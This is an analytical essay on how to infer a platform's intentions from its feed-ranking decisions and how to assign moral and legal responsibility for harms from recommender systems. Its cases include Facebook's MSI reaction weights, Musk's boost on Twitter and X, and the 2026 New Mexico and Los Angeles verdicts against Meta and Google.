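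*The Knobe Effect* reports that researchers have found the same pattern with other stories, in other cultures and at other ages, but they disagree about its cause. It may be a bias, in which people first decide that the chairman is to blame and then choose a word that conveys blame. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman gave an explanation of this kind. Knobe argued in reply, in a later article, that moral considerations affect how people apply the concept itself, not only how they talk.

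Another possible explanation is that people call a side effect intentional when someone knowingly accepts it as a drawback of getting what he wants. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Machery (2008) used stories with no moral content, including one about a man who buys a large smoothie and says he doesn't care what comes with it. When the drink costs an extra dollar, most people think he paid the dollar intentionally. When it comes in a free souvenir cup, far fewer think he got the cup intentionally. On this account, "intentionally" is a reasonable word for what the chairman does when he knowingly accepts environmental damage to make a profit, whereas in the help story he has no such drawback to accept.

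If Machery is right, the result is a sensible feature of the concept of intention. The question remains open, and the many replications can't settle it, because errors such as optical illusions are also reliable. But an investigator can avoid the word "intention" by asking separately what staff aimed at, what they expected and what harm they accepted to achieve their aim.

It also helps to imagine a benefit in place of the harm. Suppose the messages show only that staff expected more quarrels as a side effect and were indifferent to them. If similar messages about a rise in blood donations wouldn't convince anyone that staff were aiming at the rise, these messages don't show that staff were aiming at quarrels.

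### How a company can intend anything

It is less obvious that a company has a mind than that its chairman does, and its employees often want different things. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can have its own intentions because it has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who decides what and policies that mark a decision as the company's. If a proposal passes through this structure for a reason that the policies recognise, the company acts for that reason, even if the individuals who approved it had private reasons, such as pleasing the boss.

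In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit add an argument from voting. Suppose three executives are considering a fix for a feed, and each will support it only if the feed is doing harm and the company can afford the fix.

| | Is the feed doing harm? | Can the company afford the fix? | Adopt the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
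| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose most of a company's executives think its feed is doing harm, and most think the company can afford the fix, yet most vote against it. The company needs a procedure to avoid contradicting itself. It could have the executives vote only on the harm and the cost and let those votes decide, but then it would adopt a fix that only one executive supports. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes are not simply the sum of its members' attitudes.

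Manuel Velasquez and other critics reply that only people can have intentions, and that attributing intentions to a corporation lets the people at fault avoid blame. An auditor doesn't have to settle this, because under either view they need the records that show who decided, on what grounds and with what information.

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that every significant new ranking change to combat problems such as fake news and spam needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments, a process staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Disagreements went up to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. His rulings are therefore about the best evidence of the company's intentions that the records can provide, whereas a data scientist's memo shows what one employee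 knew or wanted.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) began to reorganise its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The change is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former employee, later leaked a large collection of internal papers.

In public, Facebook talked about its users' well-being. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) wrote that the feed would be more about connecting with people and less about consuming media alone. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and the business to benefit in the long run.

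Internal memos and training videos also give a commercial reason, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. One employee gave both reasons in the same training video, citing an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

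Facebook measured its success in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers.

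BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that the new ranking rewarded divisive material and pressured his staff to produce it. Facebook's data scientists passed the complaint on in a memo and agreed that the approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In April 2019, company researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team thought the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents worked best.

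The history of the "angry" reaction is the easiest to follow because its weight changed several times. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructs it from the leaked papers.

| Period | What staff had learned | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam and abuse, and a colleague replied, "It's possible" | Counted every emoji reaction as five likes |
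| 2018 | Many users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse | Cut all reactions to four likes |
| 2019 | Posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material | Began to demote some of these posts, but rejected a worldwide cut in the weight |
| 2020 | Users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions | Cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, then "angry" to zero in September |

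These papers don't show that Facebook aimed at anger. "Love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" had the same weight as "angry" in 2017, and by 2020 people were clicking "love" about 26 times as often as "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* therefore objects to the headline "five points for anger" and proposes one about new emojis with unintended consequences. That description is fair for 2017, when staff suspected the consequences but, unlike Knobe's chairman, had no firm forecast of them. It is much less fair for two years later, when the company's own data had confirmed the consequences and the weight was still four.

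Critics who argue from effects alone make a related mistake. In 2019, before its 2021 report on the leaked papers, Nieman Lab described a study that found angry reactions dominating many Facebook pages about fourteen months after the ranking change. Nieman Lab added that such content might have risen regardless of the ranking. A rise in anger after a ranking change may not be an effect of the change, and if it is, critics still have to establish whether anyone intended it.

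Rieder and colleagues recommend studying secretive platforms from many sides, and they treat what a company chooses to disclose and withhold as a finding in itself. In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. This suggests that somebody expected the real figure to look bad or feared that posters would exploit it.

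### What a company gives up

After Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site didn't change. The three years of delay are therefore weak evidence of how Facebook ranked civility against engagement, unless the people who blocked the change expected it to reduce engagement. The papers suggest they had a different worry, since a staff member wrote that caution had won and that the company had preferred not to treat one emotion differently from another.

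A decision that forced the company to trade one goal off against another is better evidence of its values than that delay or its public statements. This holds only if the people deciding knew about the effects on both goals, the alternative was feasible, and no third goal explains the choice just as well.

In a hypothetical case, a company considers four changes, each of which would reduce quarrels by a tenth. It adopts one that would lose no daily users and one that would lose 0.1% of them, and rejects two that would lose 0.5% and 1%. Its managers evidently think the reduction is worth losing 0.1% of daily users but not 0.5%. A single decision would have revealed only one of these limits, so auditors should ask for the whole series of proposals, including those the company adopted without debate.

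Facebook made a decision of this kind in 2020. Its ranking favoured posts that people were likely to share or comment on as the posts passed down a chain of reshares. That spring, the company removed this boost for civic and health posts after early tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed removing it more widely. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

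This is much stronger evidence than the history of the angry reaction, because the person with the final say said which goal would take priority. But engagement didn't always come first, since Facebook had already accepted the change where it thought false content was most harmful, and nobody outside the company knows how large a loss he would have considered "material". MSI was also supposed to measure something good for users. Somebody who trusted it could sincerely think that a drop in MSI meant fewer worthwhile conversations, although by then Facebook's staff had been warning for more than a year that the measure rewarded outrage.

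Another proposal, Sparing Sharing, is harder to interpret. It would have reduced the spread of posts favoured by hyperactive users, who were far more partisan than average. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that Zuckerberg approved it but cut its strength by 80%. Engagement was only one of the considerations, as Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried about its effect on publishers with enthusiastic followers. Executives also knew that such changes affected conservatives more in the United States, where conservatives were already accusing Facebook of bias. Carlos Gomez Uribe, whose team made the proposal, says the opposite was true in other countries.

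The operator could therefore have weakened Sparing Sharing because it preferred engagement, feared political trouble or sincerely cared about fairness. To tell these motives apart, an auditor would look for proposals that would reduce engagement but affect both parties equally, and for others that would reduce one party's reach without reducing engagement.

The same test can count in a company's favour. In its results for 2017, Facebook (2018) reported that changes including fewer viral videos had cut use of the site by about 50 million hours a day, a reduction that Fortune (2018) put at roughly 5%. A critic who thinks that Facebook only ever maximised time spent has to explain why it gave up those hours. Facebook may also have accepted the loss for the sake of a later benefit to itself. After the 2018 change, time on the site fell as predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number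 of people using Facebook each day mostly improved.

Revealed preference is better evidence of what a company values than of what a user scrolling at midnight values. Executives had months to think, received written advice and could reverse the decision later, so they can't easily claim they acted on impulse.

Meta disputes the journalists' conclusions. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) denies that the company ignores inconvenient research and accuses the newspaper of quoting selectively. He argues that some proposed fixes damage other important goals more than the problem they address does, so rejecting a researcher's idea doesn't show indifference. Other spokespeople told the Journal that American divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and that people will find ways to exploit any ranking.

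Clegg is right that a rejected memo proves little, and leaked papers are not a random sample of a company's decisions. But he appeals to trade-offs without saying what the other goals were or how much the rejected changes would have harmed them, and that information would decide the question. Meta could answer its critics by publishing every proposal from those years to reduce divisive content, along with its measured effects and whether Meta adopted it.

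### Interventions by an owner

Intention is easier to establish when somebody orders a result directly. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, a post by Elon Musk got about 9 million views, and a similar one by President Biden got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk flew back to California that night and that about 80 people worked on the problem under threat of dismissal. By Monday afternoon, Twitter was multiplying the scores of his posts by 1,000 and exempting them from its filters and from the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed.

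The engineers considered innocent explanations for Musk's low reach. Many people had blocked or muted him, and some engineers estimated that his posts were appearing only about half as often as they should. That might justify roughly doubling his reach, but not a score high enough to put him above everybody else, which is the only plausible purpose of a multiplier that applies to a single person. The boost is better evidence that Musk wanted to be seen than that he had a political aim, since the post that started it was about football.

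Fortune (2023) reports that Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. That same week, he joked about his posts being force-fed to Twitter and promised "adjustments" to the algorithm. Platformer's sources said that the multiplier was lower but still in place on Tuesday.

The episode also affects how to interpret another result. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that Musk's account was far more visible on Twitter with ranking than without it. Its feeds date from February 11 to 27, 2023, mostly after the reported boost, so some of the visibility that seemed due to his fame may have come from the multiplier. Researchers could compare the feeds day by day, though they would have very little data from before the change.

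Graham and Andrejevic (2024) later tried to detect an intervention from outside by comparing Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts from January to October 2024. After July 13, the day he endorsed Donald Trump, views of his posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the others. His views were therefore about 52% higher than if they had grown at the same rate as theirs (2.38/1.57).

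This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that Musk's view counts would have moved in parallel with everyone else's if X had changed nothing. That assumption is harder to defend around July 13, because people had new reasons to read Musk in particular. Trump survived an assassination attempt that day, as Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out, and Musk had just entered the campaign.

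Likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and by about 46% for the others. This gap is a further hint that X pushed his posts on people who didn't much care for them, but it would also appear if news coverage brought him curious readers who were not admirers.

The evidence of a partisan boost is weaker still. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports that Republican accounts gained extra views after mid-July but that retweets showed no significant partisan difference. The comparison covered five accounts on each side, and Pixel Envy notes that the Democrats were politicians or party leaders while the Republicans were mostly commentators. Graham and Andrejevic write that nobody can be sure without access to X's internal workings, but add that it would be surprising if Musk were not tilting the platform, given what he did in 2023. His record makes the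 suspicion more reasonable, but it can't replace evidence about 2024.

French judges may obtain better evidence than studies of view counts can provide, because they can demand internal records. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May investigating judges took over a probe into alleged abuse of algorithms at X, after Musk failed to appear for questioning in April. The investigation does not itself establish that any abuse occurred.

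TikTok presents the opposite problem, because its US business has new owners but there is no known order from them to change what it recommends. In January 2026 a joint venture controlled mainly by American and other non-Chinese investors took over that business, while TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept a stake of just under 20%. The venture committed to retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. If political videos gain or lose reach afterwards, the new owners may have wanted that, or it may only be a result of training the model on data from a different group of people.

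The partisan skew that Ibrahim and colleagues measured in 2024 predates the sale, so auditors can use it as a baseline. If they repeated the test and found that the skew had changed, they would know the handover mattered. They would still need records of what the new managers asked for and whether those managers kept the result after seeing it.

### Whether pressure excuses a company

Owners usually don't dictate how a system ranks content, and the pressure on the ranking comes from money. Nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020 came from selling users' attention to advertisers. Teams feel that pressure through retention metrics, because a team that must not reduce the number of daily users will drop a fix that does. A test that runs for a few weeks will detect users who leave at once, but not those who slowly come to dislike the platform.

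Competition adds to the pressure. Suppose two rival platforms each choose between engagement ranking and a calmer ranking. The table shows one platform's yearly profit in invented units.

| | Rival uses engagement ranking | Rival uses calmer ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses engagement ranking | 8 | 12 |
| Company uses calmer ranking | 5 | 10 |

Each company earns more with engagement ranking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose it and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both chose the calmer ranking.

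A defender of the company can say that blame requires a reasonable alternative, and that this company has none. If it changes alone, its users move to the rival and quarrel there, so the company loses money and the public gains very little. Its directors might also replace any manager who tried to make the change. On this view, the blame belongs to the market, or to the legislators who failed to regulate it.

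A reason for doing something does not by itself excuse it. A factory owner who says he dumps waste in a river because disposal is expensive has explained the dumping, but he has also admitted to it. We excuse people who act under duress when the threat is severe and they have no decent way out, as when a clerk opens the safe at gunpoint. A smaller profit is seldom that severe a threat. When Facebook reported the 5% fall in time spent, its chief operating officer told investors that the business was strong, so the company could evidently survive some loss of engagement.

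Part of the pressure came from inside the company. Facebook's leaders chose MSI as a measure of success and gave product managers their goals. An executive who sets a target can't later tell the public that the market imposed it.

Competitive pressure therefore excuses some companies more than others. A small platform close to bankruptcy has a better case than a dominant one with large profits, and no company has much of a case for keeping a harmful rule that costs little to remove. Legislators can also test the excuse. In the table, both companies would gain from a law that made everyone adopt the calmer ranking, so a company that really can't change its feed because of its rivals should welcome such a law. If it lobbies against the law, competition isn't its only reason for keeping its current feed.

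### Ignorance a company could have cured

Companies also say they didn't know. James Barnes, a former Facebook employee, told the Journal that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. This is believable for January 2018, but less so after each later survey and memo.

Operators sometimes don't know what their systems are doing only because nobody has checked. Facebook tried to limit harmful posts by cutting their ranking scores, often by half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed. Staff had meant to demote these posts and believed they had, but checking the highest scores would have shown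 them otherwise.

An investigator who accepts every claim of ignorance gives companies a reason not to study the harms their systems may cause. Clegg makes a similar point in Meta's defence when he writes that it would be more worrying if the company did no such research. He is right, and a company that studies its own feed shouldn't be judged more harshly than one that avoids doing so. If a company had specific reasons to suspect a harm, held the data and could have checked with little effort, an investigator can reasonably treat it as if it had known what the check would have found.

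This standard wouldn't cover how Polish parties rewrote their posts in 2019, because no employee could have looked that up in 2017. But the company could have started asking the parties soon after the launch, so its ignorance from then on was partly its own choice.

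## Assigning responsibility, in ethics and in court

Finding out whose values a feed reflects doesn't settle who is responsible for what it does, though evidence about the first is often relevant to the second. A company may have to answer for a harm it neither wanted nor foresaw, just as dog owners pay for bites they did their best to prevent and a restaurant owner answers for bad oysters a cook served. Conversely, a small shareholder who loves online quarrels but has no say over the ranking has nothing to answer for. Responsibility can mean deserving blame, owing money, owing an explanation or having to put things right, and different people may be responsible in each sense.

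Suppose somebody falsely posts that a baker has been poisoning dogs. Two years earlier, a team at the platform gave predicted replies a heavy weight to encourage conversation. The model predicts that the post will draw replies and shows it to half a million people. Forty thousand of them write one angry comment each, and the baker closes her shop. The accuser did wrong, but the post would probably not have closed the shop if only ten neighbours had read it. The rest of the harm came from the target the team set, the model that spread the post and the people who commented.

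### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials" (1980). Because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued that each official answers for their own contribution unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them, and that sharing the work doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. He rejected the easier solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole.

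In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), Helen Nissenbaum examined how hard it is to assign responsibility when many people contribute to a software failure. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, testers, managers and the engineers who left out a mechanical safety lock had all contributed. Nissenbaum also described three habits that make responsibility harder to assign: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it.

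In the baker's case, this approach leads to particular employees. Somebody approved the reply weight, and somebody may have read later reports of pile-ons and left the weight unchanged. Facebook's internal papers from 2018 to 2020 show that outsiders can sometimes identify such people. The approach works less well for the crowd. Each of the forty thousand is responsible for one rude comment, but none of them closed the shop alone, and it seems wrong to hold any one person responsible for all of the harm. Those who arrived late have a weaker excuse, because they could see how many people had already commented.

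### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, and a machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways its makers could neither predict nor prevent. Matthias argued that better record-keeping can't solve this problem, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

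People can usually be blamed for a harm if they could foresee that kind of harm, even if they couldn't predict the particular case. We would blame someone who let a hundred untrained dogs loose in a park, even though they couldn't predict which child would be bitten. The same applies to the engineers, who couldn't have predicted that the model would pick out the post about the baker. The makers of a feed also have more control than Matthias assumes, because staff still set the weights. His argument is strongest for the first pile-on a platform produces, because by the hundredth the staff know what the system does.

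Deborah Johnson replied in "Technology with No Human Responsibility?" (2015) that technology doesn't create a responsibility gap by itself, because people decide whether to release a system that nobody can answer for. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in "Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" (2021), separated gaps in blame from gaps in explanation, in public accountability and in people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. That distinction helps the baker, who may find nobody who deserves much blame and still be owed an account of why half a million people saw the post. If the company kept no record of the predictions and weights that spread the post, the company created the gap in explanation.

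### Responsibility without fault, and responsibility for what happens next

In "Faultless Responsibility" (2016), Luciano Floridi considers harms that result from many acts, each harmless or nearly so. He proposes holding all the agents in the causal network fully responsible by default, whatever they intended or knew, unless they can show why the default shouldn't apply. He models this on strict liability, the legal rule that makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it took every care. Because the aim is to make agents more careful rather than to punish them, they have to know the rule in advance.

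This default closes Matthias's gap completely. But it makes the manager who kept the weight and a reader who replied "is this true?" fully responsible for the same ruined shop, at least initially. Neither of them learns from it what to do differently, and an ordinary reader can't find out which replies will add to a pile-on. The default makes more sense for the company, which can study the whole network and change how it works.

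Iris Marion Young, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), distinguished liability for past wrongs from a shared responsibility to change the arrangements that keep producing them. Her main example was the sweatshop. Someone who buys a shirt hasn't wronged the worker who sewed it in the way a cruel foreman has, but the buyer does take part in the system that employs both worker and foreman. In Young's view, how much each participant ought to do depends on their power over the process, the privilege they get from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others.

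On Young's account, the operator has the most to do, because it has the power to change the weight and makes money from the feed. Advertisers also have some power and make some money from the feed. Individual users have little power, but they can organise. So can the small shopkeepers who might be next, and who have the strongest interest in a change. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that Young lets people off too lightly for the past. Someone who had a duty to change something last year and didn't is now to blame for that. The objection matters a good deal for a feed, because an operator could otherwise promise improvements every year and never answer for the year before.

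### Clegg's shopper and cook

In a 2021 essay for Facebook, Nick Clegg argued for shared responsibility by comparing the feed to a dinner. You fill a basket at the supermarket with things you like, and your partner decides what to cook and how much of each ingredient to use. Clegg thought a Facebook feed was much the same kind of joint effort, since people choose their friends, pages and groups and the algorithm ranks the resulting posts.

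Clegg was right that users and the operator both shape a feed. Somebody who writes an abusive comment can't blame the ranking system. But his story gives the shopper and the cook roughly equal control, whereas a feed's operator has much more control than any user. The operator serves billions of people, can change the ranking system overnight and doesn't show anyone how it works. A user who dislikes the result can change only their own activity, without knowing how the system will respond.

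Platforms now choose most of what people see on Facebook and Instagram, a choice users once made through their friends and follows, which supply only a small part of the feed on the figures in *The Missing Link*. Sataua (2026) reports in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* that Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, has compared Instagram to a grocer who delivers more chocolate whenever your supply runs low. Yet when Magid switched his own Facebook feed to chronological order, he found it boring and went back to the ranked feed.

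People who jointly cause a harm don't necessarily have equal duties to prevent it. The company could have prevented the baker's ruin with one decision, while the crowd would have needed thousands. Clegg himself concluded that platforms should explain their systems better and give people more control over them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users already had an equal part.

### Whose speech is a feed?

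American courts have had to decide a question close to that of whose values a feed reflects, because two legal defences depend on the answer. The First Amendment protects a company's own expression from government interference. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars claims that treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided.

The leading First Amendment case is *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws limiting how platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a feed curated under a platform's own standards as expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online"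 and apply no independent content standards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes this part of her opinion. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts they will like, because it is unclear whose idea such a feed would express.

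If companies are right that their feeds merely reflect their users, those feeds may not be anybody's protected speech. Lower courts have begun to use the footnote in this way. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that one court cited it when refusing to dismiss the District of Columbia's case against Meta, and that a New York judge did the same in a case against TikTok.

Few large feeds respond *solely* to users, however. X's staff, for example, also wrote filters for gore and spam. A court could reasonably treat the filters as editorial choices and the engagement score differently. It would then have to decide whether someone who weights replies more heavily than likes is expressing a view.

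### The dilemma for platforms

Shortly after *Moody*, a federal appeals court applied its reasoning against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died after TikTok recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit reasoned that if curating a feed is the platform's own expression, then a recommendation is the platform's own speech, and Section 230 protects platforms only against liability for other people's speech. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* notes the judges' emphasis that TikTok's algorithm was "not based solely on a user's online inputs". This is much the same distinction that Kagan drew in her footnote.

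Other courts have ruled for the platforms. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of the nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015, argued that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise Roof. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims because arranging and sorting other people's material is what publishers do, as a newspaper editor does when choosing the front page. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), which arose from the murder of ten people at a Buffalo supermarket, a New York appeals court reached a similar result by three votes to two.

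| How the company describes its feed | Under the First Amendment | Under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Our own editorial expression | Strong position after *Moody* | Weak where courts follow *Anderson* |
| Other people's posts, which we arrange as publishers do | Probably protected | Strong where courts follow *M.P.* |
| Whatever each user's behaviour calls for | Uncertain, because *Moody* left it open | Possibly protected even under *Anderson* |

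The dilemma depends on *Anderson*. The majority in *Patterson* thought the platforms were protected either way, by Section 230 if the feed was third-party content and by the First Amendment if it was their own speech. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* likewise argues that platforms use algorithms to carry out human judgements about which posts to publish and promote, and criticises two Ninth Circuit judges who want to narrow the immunity. Section 230's definitions help this side, since they cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

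The two defences therefore don't strictly contradict each other. An anthology's editor expresses something by choosing the poems, but doesn't become their author. The First Amendment doesn't protect all speech from every lawsuit, however, so the *Patterson* majority's second step was weaker than its first. The newspaper comparison could also hurt the platforms, because newspapers can be liable for what they print.

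### Two juries in March 2026

To avoid Section 230, plaintiffs' lawyers began to sue over how companies design and describe their products. Two juries reached verdicts on such claims within two days in March 2026, and they decided different things.

New Mexico sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which covers misleading statements and omissions. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The jurors could reach this verdict by comparing what Meta said with what was true, without deciding whose values the ranking carried.

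A day later, on March 25, the Los Angeles jury in the "addiction machines" trial found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube and in failing to warn users, as Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports. The jury awarded the plaintiff, known as KGM, $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube (Goldman, 2026, *Comments on the Jury Verdict*). It then awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, while Snapchat and TikTok had settled before the trial (Jarrett, 2026).

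Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so the jurors didn't have to find that anyone wanted KGM to become addicted. Their 70–30 split divides the damages between two companies whose effects nobody could separate exactly. It doesn't measure how much each app contributed to her illness.

### The New Mexico order

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second part of the New Mexico case without a jury. His August 6 ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), is the fullest account yet by an American court of who is responsible for a recommender. He held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right belonging to the whole community.

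Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a factory that can be made to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, with the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution.

The judge relied on Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who had analysed Twitter's code in 2023, for evidence of where the ranking's preferences came from. Narayanan testified that recommenders select and rank items according to goals that developers set, and that Meta could have set others. He said it could have given more weight to safety, asked users more often what they valued, or measured value over longer periods than its short experiments did. An internal presentation from 2023 said that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". The judge found that Meta had knowingly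 designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers, but he did not find that Meta wanted the harm.

Some of the strongest evidence concerned recommendations of people rather than posts. In an internal test from June 2019, teenagers owned 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to adults it classed as groomers. In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. The system could have made those connections without any engineer wanting it to. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including people whose interest is little girls.

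The judge also compared Meta's own products. He found that WhatsApp, which recommends neither posts nor people, did not contribute to the nuisance. The comparison is useful but does not isolate the effect of recommendations, because WhatsApp also has no public profiles to browse, and people mostly use it with contacts they already have.

Meta argued that other companies, and problems such as poverty and violence, also harm young people in New Mexico. Biedscheid agreed but held that this was no defence, because a cause need not be the only one. He cited a California case in which paint companies had to pay for cleaning up lead paint that others had sold too, and the rule that a defendant must take an unusually fragile victim as he finds them. But he then reduced the amount Meta owed because other companies shared responsibility. In effect, he let the division of causes affect how much Meta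 owed but not whether it was liable, which avoids having to find a true percentage.

The evidence that the ranking itself caused harm was weaker. An expert for the state estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern wouldn't have had it without social media. That figure covers every platform and feature, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Meta's ranking. Meta's experts denied that research had established any such effect, and the judge found their approach too restrictive.

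The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a fifteen-year plan, which the judge cut to five years. IAPP's *A view from DC* distinguishes the jury's penalty for past misconduct from this money, which resembles the cost of an environmental clean-up. The fund is close to what Young had in mind, except that a court imposed it on one participant.

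Meta must also stop recommending under-18s' accounts to adults they aren't connected to. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* adds that the order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, but applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the features.

### Whether design can be separated from content

Both cases depended on treating a platform's design as separate from the posts it carries. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher. Meta disputes the separation, and told the Los Angeles judge that KGM was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

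Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) also argues that the harm must come from the content. If Instagram kept its endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations but every video showed paint drying, the article reasons, nobody would be addicted or sue.

The example shows that content is necessary, but it doesn't show that design has no effect. A slot machine that never paid out wouldn't hook anybody either, and we don't conclude that its lights and levers are harmless. If fewer people stayed up all night when the same exciting videos came in a list that stopped after twenty, the endless scroll would be part of the cause.

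Goldman, a law professor, has a better objection, which doesn't depend on what causes addiction. A feed consists of other people's posts, and deciding how to present them is a publisher's job, so the line between design and publication seems illusory to him. If he is right, a plaintiff could relabel almost any editorial decision as a design choice, and small forums would face the same lawsuits as Meta. Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, also objects to states using nuisance law to have judges redesign services that carry speech.

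The line is clearer for some features than for others. The New Mexico ruling cites a case about Snapchat's speed filter, which recorded how fast a user was travelling and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving, whatever third parties had posted. Introducing a stranger to a child is also dangerous regardless of what either has posted, so the paint-drying example doesn't apply. However, a federal appeals court held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that suggesting friends was a form of publishing. Ranking posts is the hardest case because it consists entirely of choosing among them.

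Biedscheid's order gives the critics some support. He held that Section 230 didn't bar the state's claim because it concerned design. But he declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because they affect how content is presented and an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought it unfair to handicap one company, and left those features to legislators. The cases he cited also differ in their reasoning. Nevada's highest court allowed a claim against TikTok because it was about safety and not publishing, while *Anderson* allowed a claim because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

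### The Oakland trial and the appeals

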